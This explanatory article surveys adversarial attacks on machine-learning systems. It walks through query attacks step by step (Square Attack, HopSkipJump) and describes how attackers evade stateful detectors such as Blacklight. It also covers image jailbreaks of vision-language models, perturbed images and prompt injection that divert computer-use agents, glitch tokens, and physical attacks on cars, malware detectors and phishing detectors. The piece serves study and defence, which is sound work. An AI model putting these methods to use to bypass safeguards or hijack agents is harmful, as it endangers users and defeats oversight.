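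The perturbations are also fairly large, at twice the common budget of 8/255. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people who knew that some pictures were altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Smaller budgets make transfer much harder. Li and colleagues' success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% at 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. At 4/255, the stronger attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models, but 57% on Grok 4.7.

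Cleaning the picture before the model processes it can also help. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack against a method that removes noise with an image-generating model. At its strongest setting, the method reduced the attack's success rate to between 6% and 8% on three older commercial models, but it also came close to generating a new picture. They had also not designed their perturbations to survive this method. Ordinary JPEG compression had little effect, leaving success rates of 68% to 97%.

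Transfer has worked much less well for image jailbreaks, which are perturbed images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that these images barely transferred between open models, even when researchers computed them on eight models at once. *FORCE* (2025) presents a method for improving their transfer, but reports that the method is still not a practical attack on commercial models. An attacker who can't see inside a model can therefore make it misdescribe an image more reliably than make it comply with a harmful request.

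### Using the target's scores

Suppose instead that the target returns a score for every class, and the attacker has no surrogate. The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to raise one input value by a small amount h, lower it by h, and compare the losses:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. This takes two queries for each value. For the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, that makes 6,144 queries. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values and needs 301,056 queries for one gradient, or about 6 million for 20 steps of PGD.

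Attackers can save many queries by measuring how the loss changes along random directions, because each measurement then involves many input values at once. They can also give up on estimating the gradient. The Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses random search, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, explain. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

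1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe raise or lower each colour by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Send the new picture to the target. If the correct class's lead over the next-highest class has shrunk, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually become smaller, until the target makes an error or the queries run out.

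On a 224 × 224 picture, the first squares cover about 5% of the area, or 50 × 50 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a single query tests a change to 7,500 values, and if the change helps, the attacker keeps it without another query. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer combines the values of neighbouring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels independently, the attack on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares.

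The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 of the 255 steps) and a limit of 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, the attack found an error for every picture that the network had originally classified correctly. The median was 11 queries and the average was 73, which is less than a four-thousandth of what the simple method needs for one full gradient. A method that estimates gradients from random directions averaged 727 queries and failed on 1.4% of the pictures. On VGG-16, the attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures. These networks were undefended, and any wrong class counted as a success.

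### Using only the label

An attacker learns much less from a label alone. If a network confidently classifies a picture as a cat, almost every small change leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the picture closer to a different label. Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch them. Label-only attacks therefore start with a picture that the target model already puts in the wrong class and move it towards the original.

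Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack in 2018. The attacker tries a random step that brings the picture closer to the original, keeps it if the label is still wrong, and discards it otherwise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright considered this impractical against real services because it needs so many queries. One source of waste is that the attacker learns nothing from a discarded step. Their own attack, HopSkipJump, uses the steps on both sides of the boundary. Each round has three parts:

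1. **Find the boundary.** Search the line between the misclassified picture and the original by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. **Estimate a direction.** From the point on the boundary, try B tiny random steps u₁ to u_B. Record φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and compute the average (1/B) Σ φ(x + h·u_b)·u_b. Steps that keep the wrong label pull the average towards them, and the others push it away, so it points roughly straight into the wrong class's region.
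3. **Move.** Take a larger step in that direction, then search again along the line to the original. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the old one.

Label-only attacks typically take thousands of queries to make a perturbation small, while score-based attacks may take dozens or hundreds. For example, a label-only attack that uses 100 random steps and 15 other queries per round makes 5,750 queries over 50 rounds. Random variation in the target's answers doesn't rule out label-only attacks, since *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose labels vary from one query to the next.

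### Does secrecy protect a model?

Hiding the model's weights and scores makes an attack harder, but it may still be practical, depending on how many queries the service allows and how it handles them.

Rate limits alone are a weak barrier, because a limit strict enough to stop these attacks would also block many paying customers. In 2019 Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, estimating one full gradient for a 224 × 224 picture takes about two hours and 47 minutes by the simple method. The 5,750 label-only queries take just over three minutes, and 73 Square Attack queries take less than three seconds.

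Penalties for suspicious queries can hinder an attacker more than the total number of queries. If a website bans people for uploading prohibited pictures, each picture its filter catches can get the attacker banned, while pictures that pass carry almost no risk. A search that repeatedly tests the midpoint between a picture that passes and one that doesn't gets caught many times. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) points out that an attacker can find the distance to the filter's decision boundary with only one query that gets caught. One way is to start with a picture that passes and change it in small steps until the filter catches it. This takes more queries in total, but only the last one risks a ban.

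A defender can also look for the long series of nearly identical pictures that query attacks produce. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing past queries and checking whether a new one is suspiciously close to them. They also described how an attacker could respond with "query blinding", which disguises the relation between queries. According to *Blacklight* (2020), their detector catches only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker could carry on with several accounts. Blacklight computes a set of short fingerprints for every picture and rejects any query whose fingerprints match too many earlier ones, so it does not rely on account bans.

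Stateful defences work very well against standard attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that defences such as Blacklight had reduced the success of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. But those attacks do not try to avoid detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes the defences' security in its title, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes how an adaptive attacker can tune the direction and size of each step so that successive queries stay just different enough to avoid detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

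The defender can respond by treating less similar pictures as suspicious, but harmless users send similar pictures too, such as stills from a security camera that may differ only in a few moving people. Checking for other signs of an attack as well seems to help. *MalProtect* (2023) tested a query attack on malware detectors. The attack evaded unmonitored detectors more than 70% of the time on average, and it still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most tests of earlier monitoring systems. Against the paper's system, which combines several signs of an attack, it succeeded at most about 18% of the time.

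Monitoring is therefore worth having against query attacks, but a low success rate among attackers who don't know about it is poor evidence of security. Monitoring offers little protection against transfer attacks. Nie and colleagues computed their perturbations without querying the targets, so a monitor would have had only one finished image to check, with no series of near-copies to compare it with. An attacker can also combine the methods. One version of the Boundary Attack uses a surrogate's gradients to choose better steps and needs far fewer queries. For models that take images as input, the public encoders already give attackers much of the information the developer hoped to keep secret.

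## How do such attacks work on language models and models that read images and text?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An attacker can change a pixel by 3% but can change text only by swapping, adding or deleting whole tokens, so neither the budget ε nor the small gradient steps of PGD carry over directly.

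### What counts as a small change to text

Researchers replace ε with a limit on the number of edits, a requirement to preserve meaning, or both. A limit on edits isn't enough by itself, because swapping one word in "this was a good movie" can reverse the correct label. Such a limit can also exclude careful paraphrases that replace almost every word without changing the correct label.

Misspellings come closest to an invisible perturbation because people can still read the misspelled words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a network that processed news articles character by character and classified them into four topics. The network labeled an article about the South African township of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the article as science and technology with 95% confidence. The attack could change up to 10% of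 an article's characters, but it needed only 4.18% on average. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the network at least 90% confident in a wrong topic. Human readers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

Swapping whole words without changing the meaning was far harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. They required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar learned representation, and they did not replace function words. One or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. One of these was a sarcastic sentence from a negative review, in which the attack changed "good" to "terrific".

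The character-level network was easier to attack partly because it computed a representation for any string, including misspelled ones. Its representation of "pas!t" was closest to those of "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and "past" was not among the five nearest words.

### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

Gradients are still useful for text, because a language model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The loss changes smoothly with those numbers. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token, so the attacker can't simply follow the gradient, but can use it to estimate the effect of each available swap. If a token has embedding e, a replacement has embedding e′, and g is the gradient of the loss at e, then the swap changes the loss by roughly

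(e′ − e)·g.

In a made-up example, a sentiment classifier uses embeddings with only two numbers. To make it label a positive review as negative, the attacker tries to reduce the loss for the label "negative". The token to replace is "the", at (0.1, 0.3), and the gradient there is (1, −2). A candidate at (0.4, 0.9) should change the loss by 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.9. Another at (−0.2, 0.2) should change it by only −0.1, so the first candidate looks much better.

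The estimate can be wrong, because a jump from one token to another isn't a small step. Attackers therefore use it to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one. Trying every token in GPT-2's vocabulary at each of three positions would take 150,771 runs of the model, while the ranking needs one forward pass, one backward pass and some quick multiplication. Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked character swaps in the same way.

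Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the method to search for a text counterpart of universal perturbations, a short sequence of words called a trigger that would cause the same error when placed in front of any input. They started with a repeated word such as "the", averaged the gradient over a batch of reviews, replaced the trigger's words one by one, and repeated this with new batches.

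For a sentiment classifier, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words in front of each review reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express a sentiment, since adding "awful" to a review might change its correct label.

That condition is harder to check in their second experiment. The models had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model report a contradiction in 99.43% of the cases where that sentence had originally followed from the first. The word also reduced another model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50%, even though the researchers hadn't used that model in the search. But "nobody" can reverse what a sentence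 means, so some of these answers may be reasonable readings of a garbled sentence.

The same search works on models that write text if the attacker's goal is to raise the probability of a chosen kind of output. Using the smallest version of GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues computed a trigger that made the model produce racist text and also worked on a version three times as large. But such triggers are often conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect ungrammatical ones, and looks for triggers that read more naturally. An attacker who must pass these checks has fewer sequences to choose from.

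### Images bring back the small steps

Many language models now also read images. They process the vision encoder's embeddings of an image together with the text embeddings. The image embeddings don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. An attacker with the weights can compute how the probability of a chosen reply depends on each pixel, then use PGD as before.

Pixel values are also whole numbers, but one step out of 255 is a tiny change. Even a small image can be perturbed in vastly more ways than the roughly 127 trillion three-token triggers possible with GPT-2's vocabulary.

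In 2023, Carlini and colleagues, and separately Bailey and colleagues, computed images that controlled the output of open models that read images and text. Researchers have since used both computed text and altered images to bypass models' safeguards and get harmful answers.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they had trained for the purpose, and found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between them. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model didn't improve transfer. Jailbreaks partly transferred only between models with the same starting weights and pretraining but slightly different image-and-text data, and between successive saved versions of one model.

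*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* followed this up with text attacks on 16 models that each combined an existing vision encoder with an existing language model. Some did transfer, especially between models built on the same family of language models. The paper's explanation is that text is the input these language models were originally trained to read, while a picture acts more like a direct change to their internal activations. Two models can respond to the same words in much the same way and still encode them differently, so a change fitted to one model's activations may have no particular effect in another. This explanation fits the two exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues found, since closely related models are likely to have similar activations.

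This seems to conflict with the high success rates of transfer attacks that make commercial models misdescribe a picture, but those attacks have a different goal. To cause a misdescription, the attacker has to make the picture resemble a different one, and encoders trained on similar data tend to treat the same pictures as similar. Getting past a safeguard depends on how one particular language model responds to the embeddings. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on safeguards didn't test it directly.

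### Altered images and agents

A wrong description matters more when a model acts on it. Computer-use agents take a screenshot, pass it to a model that reads images and text, and turn the reply into clicks and keystrokes. Anyone who can place a picture on a page the agent visits can supply part of the model's input.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on an agent running the open model UI-TARS-7B-DPO. Researchers asked the agent to open the first recommended playlist on a website and perturbed one image among the recommendations, within an ℓ∞ budget. With the original image, the agent opened the playlist. With the perturbed image, it immediately went to a promotional page the researchers had chosen. The task and the rest of the page were harmless in both runs. This single case shows that such a diversion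 is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

*AgentHijack* (2026) sets a stricter standard for success. Its attacker controls one visible region of a web page and wants the agent to do something harmful on the user's computer. The attack succeeds only if the agent's software recognises the model's reply as a valid action and carries it out, and the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for instance with an altered configuration file or a stopped service. An attack can fail at any of these stages, so counting harmful replies alone would exaggerate the danger. However, the main experiments gave the attacker a large advantage by computing each patch on the same model it was meant to attack.

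An attacker can also mislead an agent without computing a pixel-level pattern. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), researchers added decoy icons to screenshots and asked agents to click on a particular element. Several agents, including one running Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed the right element in some screenshots, usually because they clicked on a decoy instead. The decoys were visible to people, who might sometimes click on one too.

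### How prompt injection differs

Prompt injection is another way to attack an agent through a web page. The attacker writes an instruction in ordinary language where the model will read it, such as a sentence telling any AI assistant to forward the user's emails. The attack succeeds if the model treats that sentence as a request from its user.

The attacker needs only a persuasive sentence, not gradients, a surrogate model or a special pattern of pixels. The model reads the sentence correctly but mistakenly follows an instruction from someone who has no authority over it. A perturbed image instead makes the model misread what the picture shows or react to a pattern that means nothing to a person.

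The two weaknesses therefore call for different defences. A model that ignored all instructions from web pages would resist prompt injection there but could still mistake a perturbed image of a cat for a dog. Removing faint noise from screenshots might disrupt a perturbation but would leave a written instruction readable. In July 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such progress helps anyone running an agent, but it doesn't show that the model resists computed perturbations.

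### Glitch tokens

Some strings make language models fail even though nobody optimized them for that purpose. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such strings while grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and related models by the similarity of their embeddings. The tokens nearest the centres of the groups were often odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of each token). The same few tokens appeared repeatedly, and many of them lay unusually close to the average of all the embeddings.

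When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model claimed not to hear the question, spelled out unrelated words, or replied with insults such as "You're a jerk." Some answers varied between attempts, even at a setting that should have made them identical.

The researchers then tested all 50,257 tokens on the GPT-3 model by asking it to repeat each one. It repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problematic tokens. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 merely confusing. The confusing tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

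The likely cause is how developers build the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They usually start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge neighbouring pairs that are common in a sample of text. They then train the language model, often on a different and more carefully filtered collection. A string can be common enough in the sample to get its own token but almost absent from the training text. The model then has an embedding for the token but has hardly learned how to use it.

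Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strange tokens to usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active member had posted 163,477 times, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Part of that member's username had its own token, " davidjl", which GPT-4 misread as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Developers would have good reason to filter long lists of bare numbers out of training data, which would explain why the models were rarely trained on the names.

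Once researchers knew the cause, they could look for signs of it in the weights. The input embedding of a token that never appears in training gets no useful updates, and a common training rule called weight decay may shrink it towards zero. The model also never has to predict the token, so training keeps pushing its output score down. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used such signs to search for under-trained tokens automatically, then confirmed the candidates by prompting the models. They found these tokens in many models, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, catalogued 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built a detector that looks for clusters of them in the embedding space. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead uses gradients to guide the search.

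Researchers can also use an open model to find glitch tokens in a closed one if both use the same tokenizer. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examined the embeddings of GPT-oss, an open-weight model that shares its tokenizer with GPT-5. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, which suggests they had never occurred in training. But many other odd tokens had unusually long embeddings, including some in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". Searching only for short embeddings would miss some glitch tokens, so developers also need to test how the model behaves.

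Such tests still find many failures in recent models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks for 14.88% of the tokens. The share they failed to repeat was between 6.8% and 9.6%. The tests also catch fragments such as "rastructure", which a model may have trouble handling outside the word "infrastructure", so these figures don't mean that under-training has become ten times as common since 2024.

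Some failures occur in ordinary use. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" described a library of icons, but when the name was written as "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues repaired such failures by replacing the glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same text, after which 85.1% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests. The replacement changed neither the text nor the model's weights, so for these tokens the failures came from what the model had learned about the glitch token itself. In one model, about 5% of the glitch tokens could not be replaced because they were already single bytes or other short units.

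Developers can look for glitch tokens before releasing a model by testing every token individually, since even the largest vocabulary in that study had only 262,144 entries. But a token that passes alone may still cause trouble in combination with others, and even GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Developers have no comparable list of perturbed images to test.

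## How real is the threat outside the laboratory?

Most of the attacks described so far gave the model a perturbed input as an exact list of numbers. On a street, the model receives a camera's image of the altered object, so the attacker doesn't control the exact numbers. An altered malware file or phishing page must still work after the changes. Researchers have measured success on models they trained or downloaded, on products people use and, much less often, in the records of real offences. A high success rate on a research model is weak evidence about products, and success against a product doesn't show that criminals use the method.

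### What a physical attack must survive

In a 2024 talk, Hammel showed a perturbation that made a classifier mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. It worked on the original image file but failed on a smartphone photo of the same picture and on a picture of the sign in a different pose. Camera noise, angle, lighting and background all change the pixel values, and a faint perturbation depends on those values being nearly exact. Fine detail also disappears with distance, because a sign that is 200 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 100 metres. Printers also can't reproduce every colour that a screen can.

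Attackers deal with this by simulating the changes while they compute the perturbation. If y* is the class they want, they look for the δ that minimises the average loss for that class,

E_{t∼T} [ J(θ, t(x + δ), y*) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here t is a random transformation of the picture, such as shrinking, rotating and darkening it and adding noise. T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over them. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one, averages the gradients and updates the input as in PGD. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, in 2017 and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle.

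Suppose one pattern succeeds 99% of the time in one view out of ten and never in the others, while a second succeeds 70% of the time in every view. The first averages about 10% and the second 70%, so the method selects the second. But the method only accounts for conditions the attacker simulated, and a pattern with a good average can still fail in a few views.

A printed attack needs a separate term in the loss to account for the limits of printing. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which covers a whole car in a computed texture, penalises colours that are hard to print. Removing this penalty made the attack slightly stronger.

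An adversarial patch uses a different kind of budget. The attacker may change the pixels inside a small region as much as they like but can't touch the rest of the picture:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p.

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, p is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A patch may cover only a few per cent of the picture. Its strong contrasts show up on camera much better than a faint pattern does, and Hammel also recommends larger stickers to resist noise. An attacker can make one patch that works in many scenes by averaging over many pictures and positions as well as transformations. In 2017 Brown and colleagues printed a round sticker that made a classifier report a toaster when they laid it next to a banana. The sticker was easy to see, though few people would guess its purpose.

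### Traffic signs and real cars

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues carried out the best-known physical attack by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier was a research model, and they had its weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a car.

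Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign from a detector, a network that both finds and identifies signs in a scene, and computed each attack on two public detectors. They then drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 towards the altered signs on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times.

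| Attack | Success when reproduced on the original paper's own model | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked on all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Research results were also a poor guide to which attack would work, since the attack with the best results failed on every car, while the attack with the worst reliably fooled one car.

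Part of the reason may be that the cars store detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign until they passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

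Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds each time with probability p. An attack that hides the sign must succeed every time, so it works with probability pⁿ. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten chances, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time per chance works on only 35% of drives, while a false sign that succeeds 10% of the time per chance works on 65%. Successive video frames aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the difference can be very large. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Averaging over transformations doesn't solve this problem, because a hiding attack also has to work in the worst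 views.

Memory can't explain every failure, though. All six attacks failed on one car that didn't keep stop signs in memory, and the only car that any attack fooled did keep them. The perturbations probably also transferred poorly to whatever models the manufacturers used.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried the easier task of making false signs appear. They used an image-generating model to produce pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. Someone could display such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The researchers drove two production cars past their pictures ten times in each setup, and the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign on 97% of the drives.

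These pictures also transferred far better than older ones. In computer tests on eight detectors, their average success rate was 82.7%. SIB reached 98.6% on the detector its designers had used to compute it, but mostly stayed below 5% on the others. When the researchers showed pictures to 121 people, 21% thought the new attack contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, so most drivers wouldn't obey it. But it isn't well disguised, since only 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life.

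The tests on cars counted an attack as a success if the sign appeared on the car's display, so they don't show that either car would have braked. In a driving simulator, the new picture of a stop sign, which the car recognised early enough to react, made it stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never did. In a separate outdoor test, the new picture worked from as far as 30 metres away, and SIB from about 15 metres. Current evidence suggests that hiding a real sign from a commercial car is difficult, but that creating a false one can be practical.

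### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one. If the shift is d pixels, the distance is

Z = f·B / d,

where B is the gap between the lenses and f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels.

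To find d, the software compares a small area of the left picture with candidate areas in the right one and chooses the best match. Repeated patterns make this ambiguous. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at pixel x for a shift of d, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for any whole number n,

as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains. If stripes on the object 20 metres away repeat every 15 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels fits about as well as the correct 15, and the software may place the object at 10 metres.

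*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reported tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The test car's system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in all the sensors, matching algorithms and AI models they tested. A pattern could also make an obstacle look farther away, and a small, well-placed pattern was enough. The university did not say how large the error was in metres.

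Others had already exploited stereo matching before the Florida announcement, which calls the vulnerability "previously overlooked". In *DoubleStar* (2022), Zhou, Yan and colleagues used light to attack obstacle avoidance. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), that attack works from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. *DepthVanish* studied patches with repeated patterns the year before the Florida announcement, and found that simple repetition wasn't always enough. One patch with simple repetition, placed 7 metres away, gave a reading of 7.1 metres. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated pieces, so that they formed stripes, made the attack much stronger. Because the exact design of the pattern matters, the Florida result doesn't mean that any striped shirt will stop a car.

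Other recent studies give examples of two opposite errors. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), camouflage on one car shifted its perceived position by up to 0.91 metres as a second car approached. The first car seemed to be moving into the second car's path, so the second car's driving system braked hard. The opposite error, missing a real obstacle, can be worse. In a test described in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo did not recognise the textured car as an obstacle and drove into the back of it.

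Stereo matching is unusual because the weakness isn't specific to neural networks. The Florida team also found it in traditional algorithms, and Rampazzi pointed out that it can occur without an attacker, such as when a camera films a striped fence. The team's defence therefore targets the ambiguity of repeated patterns, which training a network on more stripes would not remove. For traditional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises these patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong depth. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to the patterns.

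### Malware that still has to run

Attackers have a clearer motive to evade malware detectors, but they can't change a program as freely as a picture. If they alter a few bytes at random, it may crash. Write z for the malicious file, φ(z) for the list of numbers that the detector computes from it, and f for the classifier. The attacker needs a new file z′ such that

- f(φ(z′)) = harmless, and
- z′ still does the same damage as z.

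A gradient can show which change to a file's features, φ(z), would help an attacker, but there may be no working file with the changed features. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, treats the existence of such a file as a condition for using gradient attacks on malware detectors.

*Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) describes two ways attackers usually keep a file working after they alter it. They can alter only parts of the file that never run, such as extra bytes at the end, which takes little effort but leaves them less to change. Or they can make deeper changes and run each new version in an emulator to check that it still works, which takes more effort.

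Both approaches have had high success rates against research models. In one experiment that Li describes, attackers altered Android malware while preserving its function and got at least 63% of it past a neural network that was about 98% accurate on unaltered apps. In another, adding data to programs fooled networks that examine software as images. The networks misclassified 98.9% of the Windows programs and 96.5% of the programs for connected devices, all of which still ran.

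The best-known successful attack on a product came in 2019. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on machine learning, strongly favoured files resembling a certain computer game. When they appended text from the game to 384 malicious files, nearly 90% got past the detector. The method closely resembles padding spam with innocent words, and it did not require computing a perturbation for each file.

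A more recent study used gradients to attack a product with over a billion users. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) targeted the file-type classifier that Gmail uses to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes misled the classifier in 90% of cases, so the wrong scanner checked the file and the researchers could send malware through Gmail. Google has since deployed a stronger version, and changing 50 bytes misled it only 20% of the time. This is good evidence that computed perturbations can defeat a deployed product. However, the researchers worked with Google's engineers, and the classifier's weights were public.

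MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the Cylance bypass in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue includes both demonstrations by researchers and actual crimes. In one crime, someone used forged driving licences and photographs of themselves in different wigs to pass an identity check and defraud California's unemployment scheme. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from ATLAS and elsewhere and questioned how many should count as real-world attacks. Some wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked a product without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to attack it. The Cylance bypass would be useful to a criminal, but the published case shows only that researchers could do it.

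### Phishing pages that still have to persuade

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords. It must still convince its victims, which rules out many large changes. Some detectors take a screenshot, compare its logo or layout with those of well-known brands, and check whether the page's address belongs to the brand it resembles. If the page resembles none of these brands, they treat it as harmless, since most pages don't belong to a listed brand.

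Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven such detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023. The detectors did much worse than on the curated datasets their designers had used. Some attackers got past them by removing the logo or the login form, changing the logo's colour, or writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals. Others used logos that the detectors confused with those of harmless sites. When Ji and colleagues altered logos themselves, both simple changes and computed perturbations defeated the detectors that rely on logos. The computed perturbations also transferred between detectors, but only the simple changes have a clear record of use by attackers.

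An attacker can even leave the final image unchanged. Yuan, Rado and colleagues noted in *I can't recognize (yet)* that one detector takes its screenshot after two seconds, while an average web page takes 7.2 seconds to load. They made logos appear gradually, from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp, which required no gradients or knowledge of the detector's weights. When only a quarter of the logo was visible, the detection rates of two leading research systems fell from 100% to 0%, and a third system still detected 30%. In a study with 247 participants, people generally noticed a difference when loading took more than three seconds, but they still trusted 70% of the altered pages.

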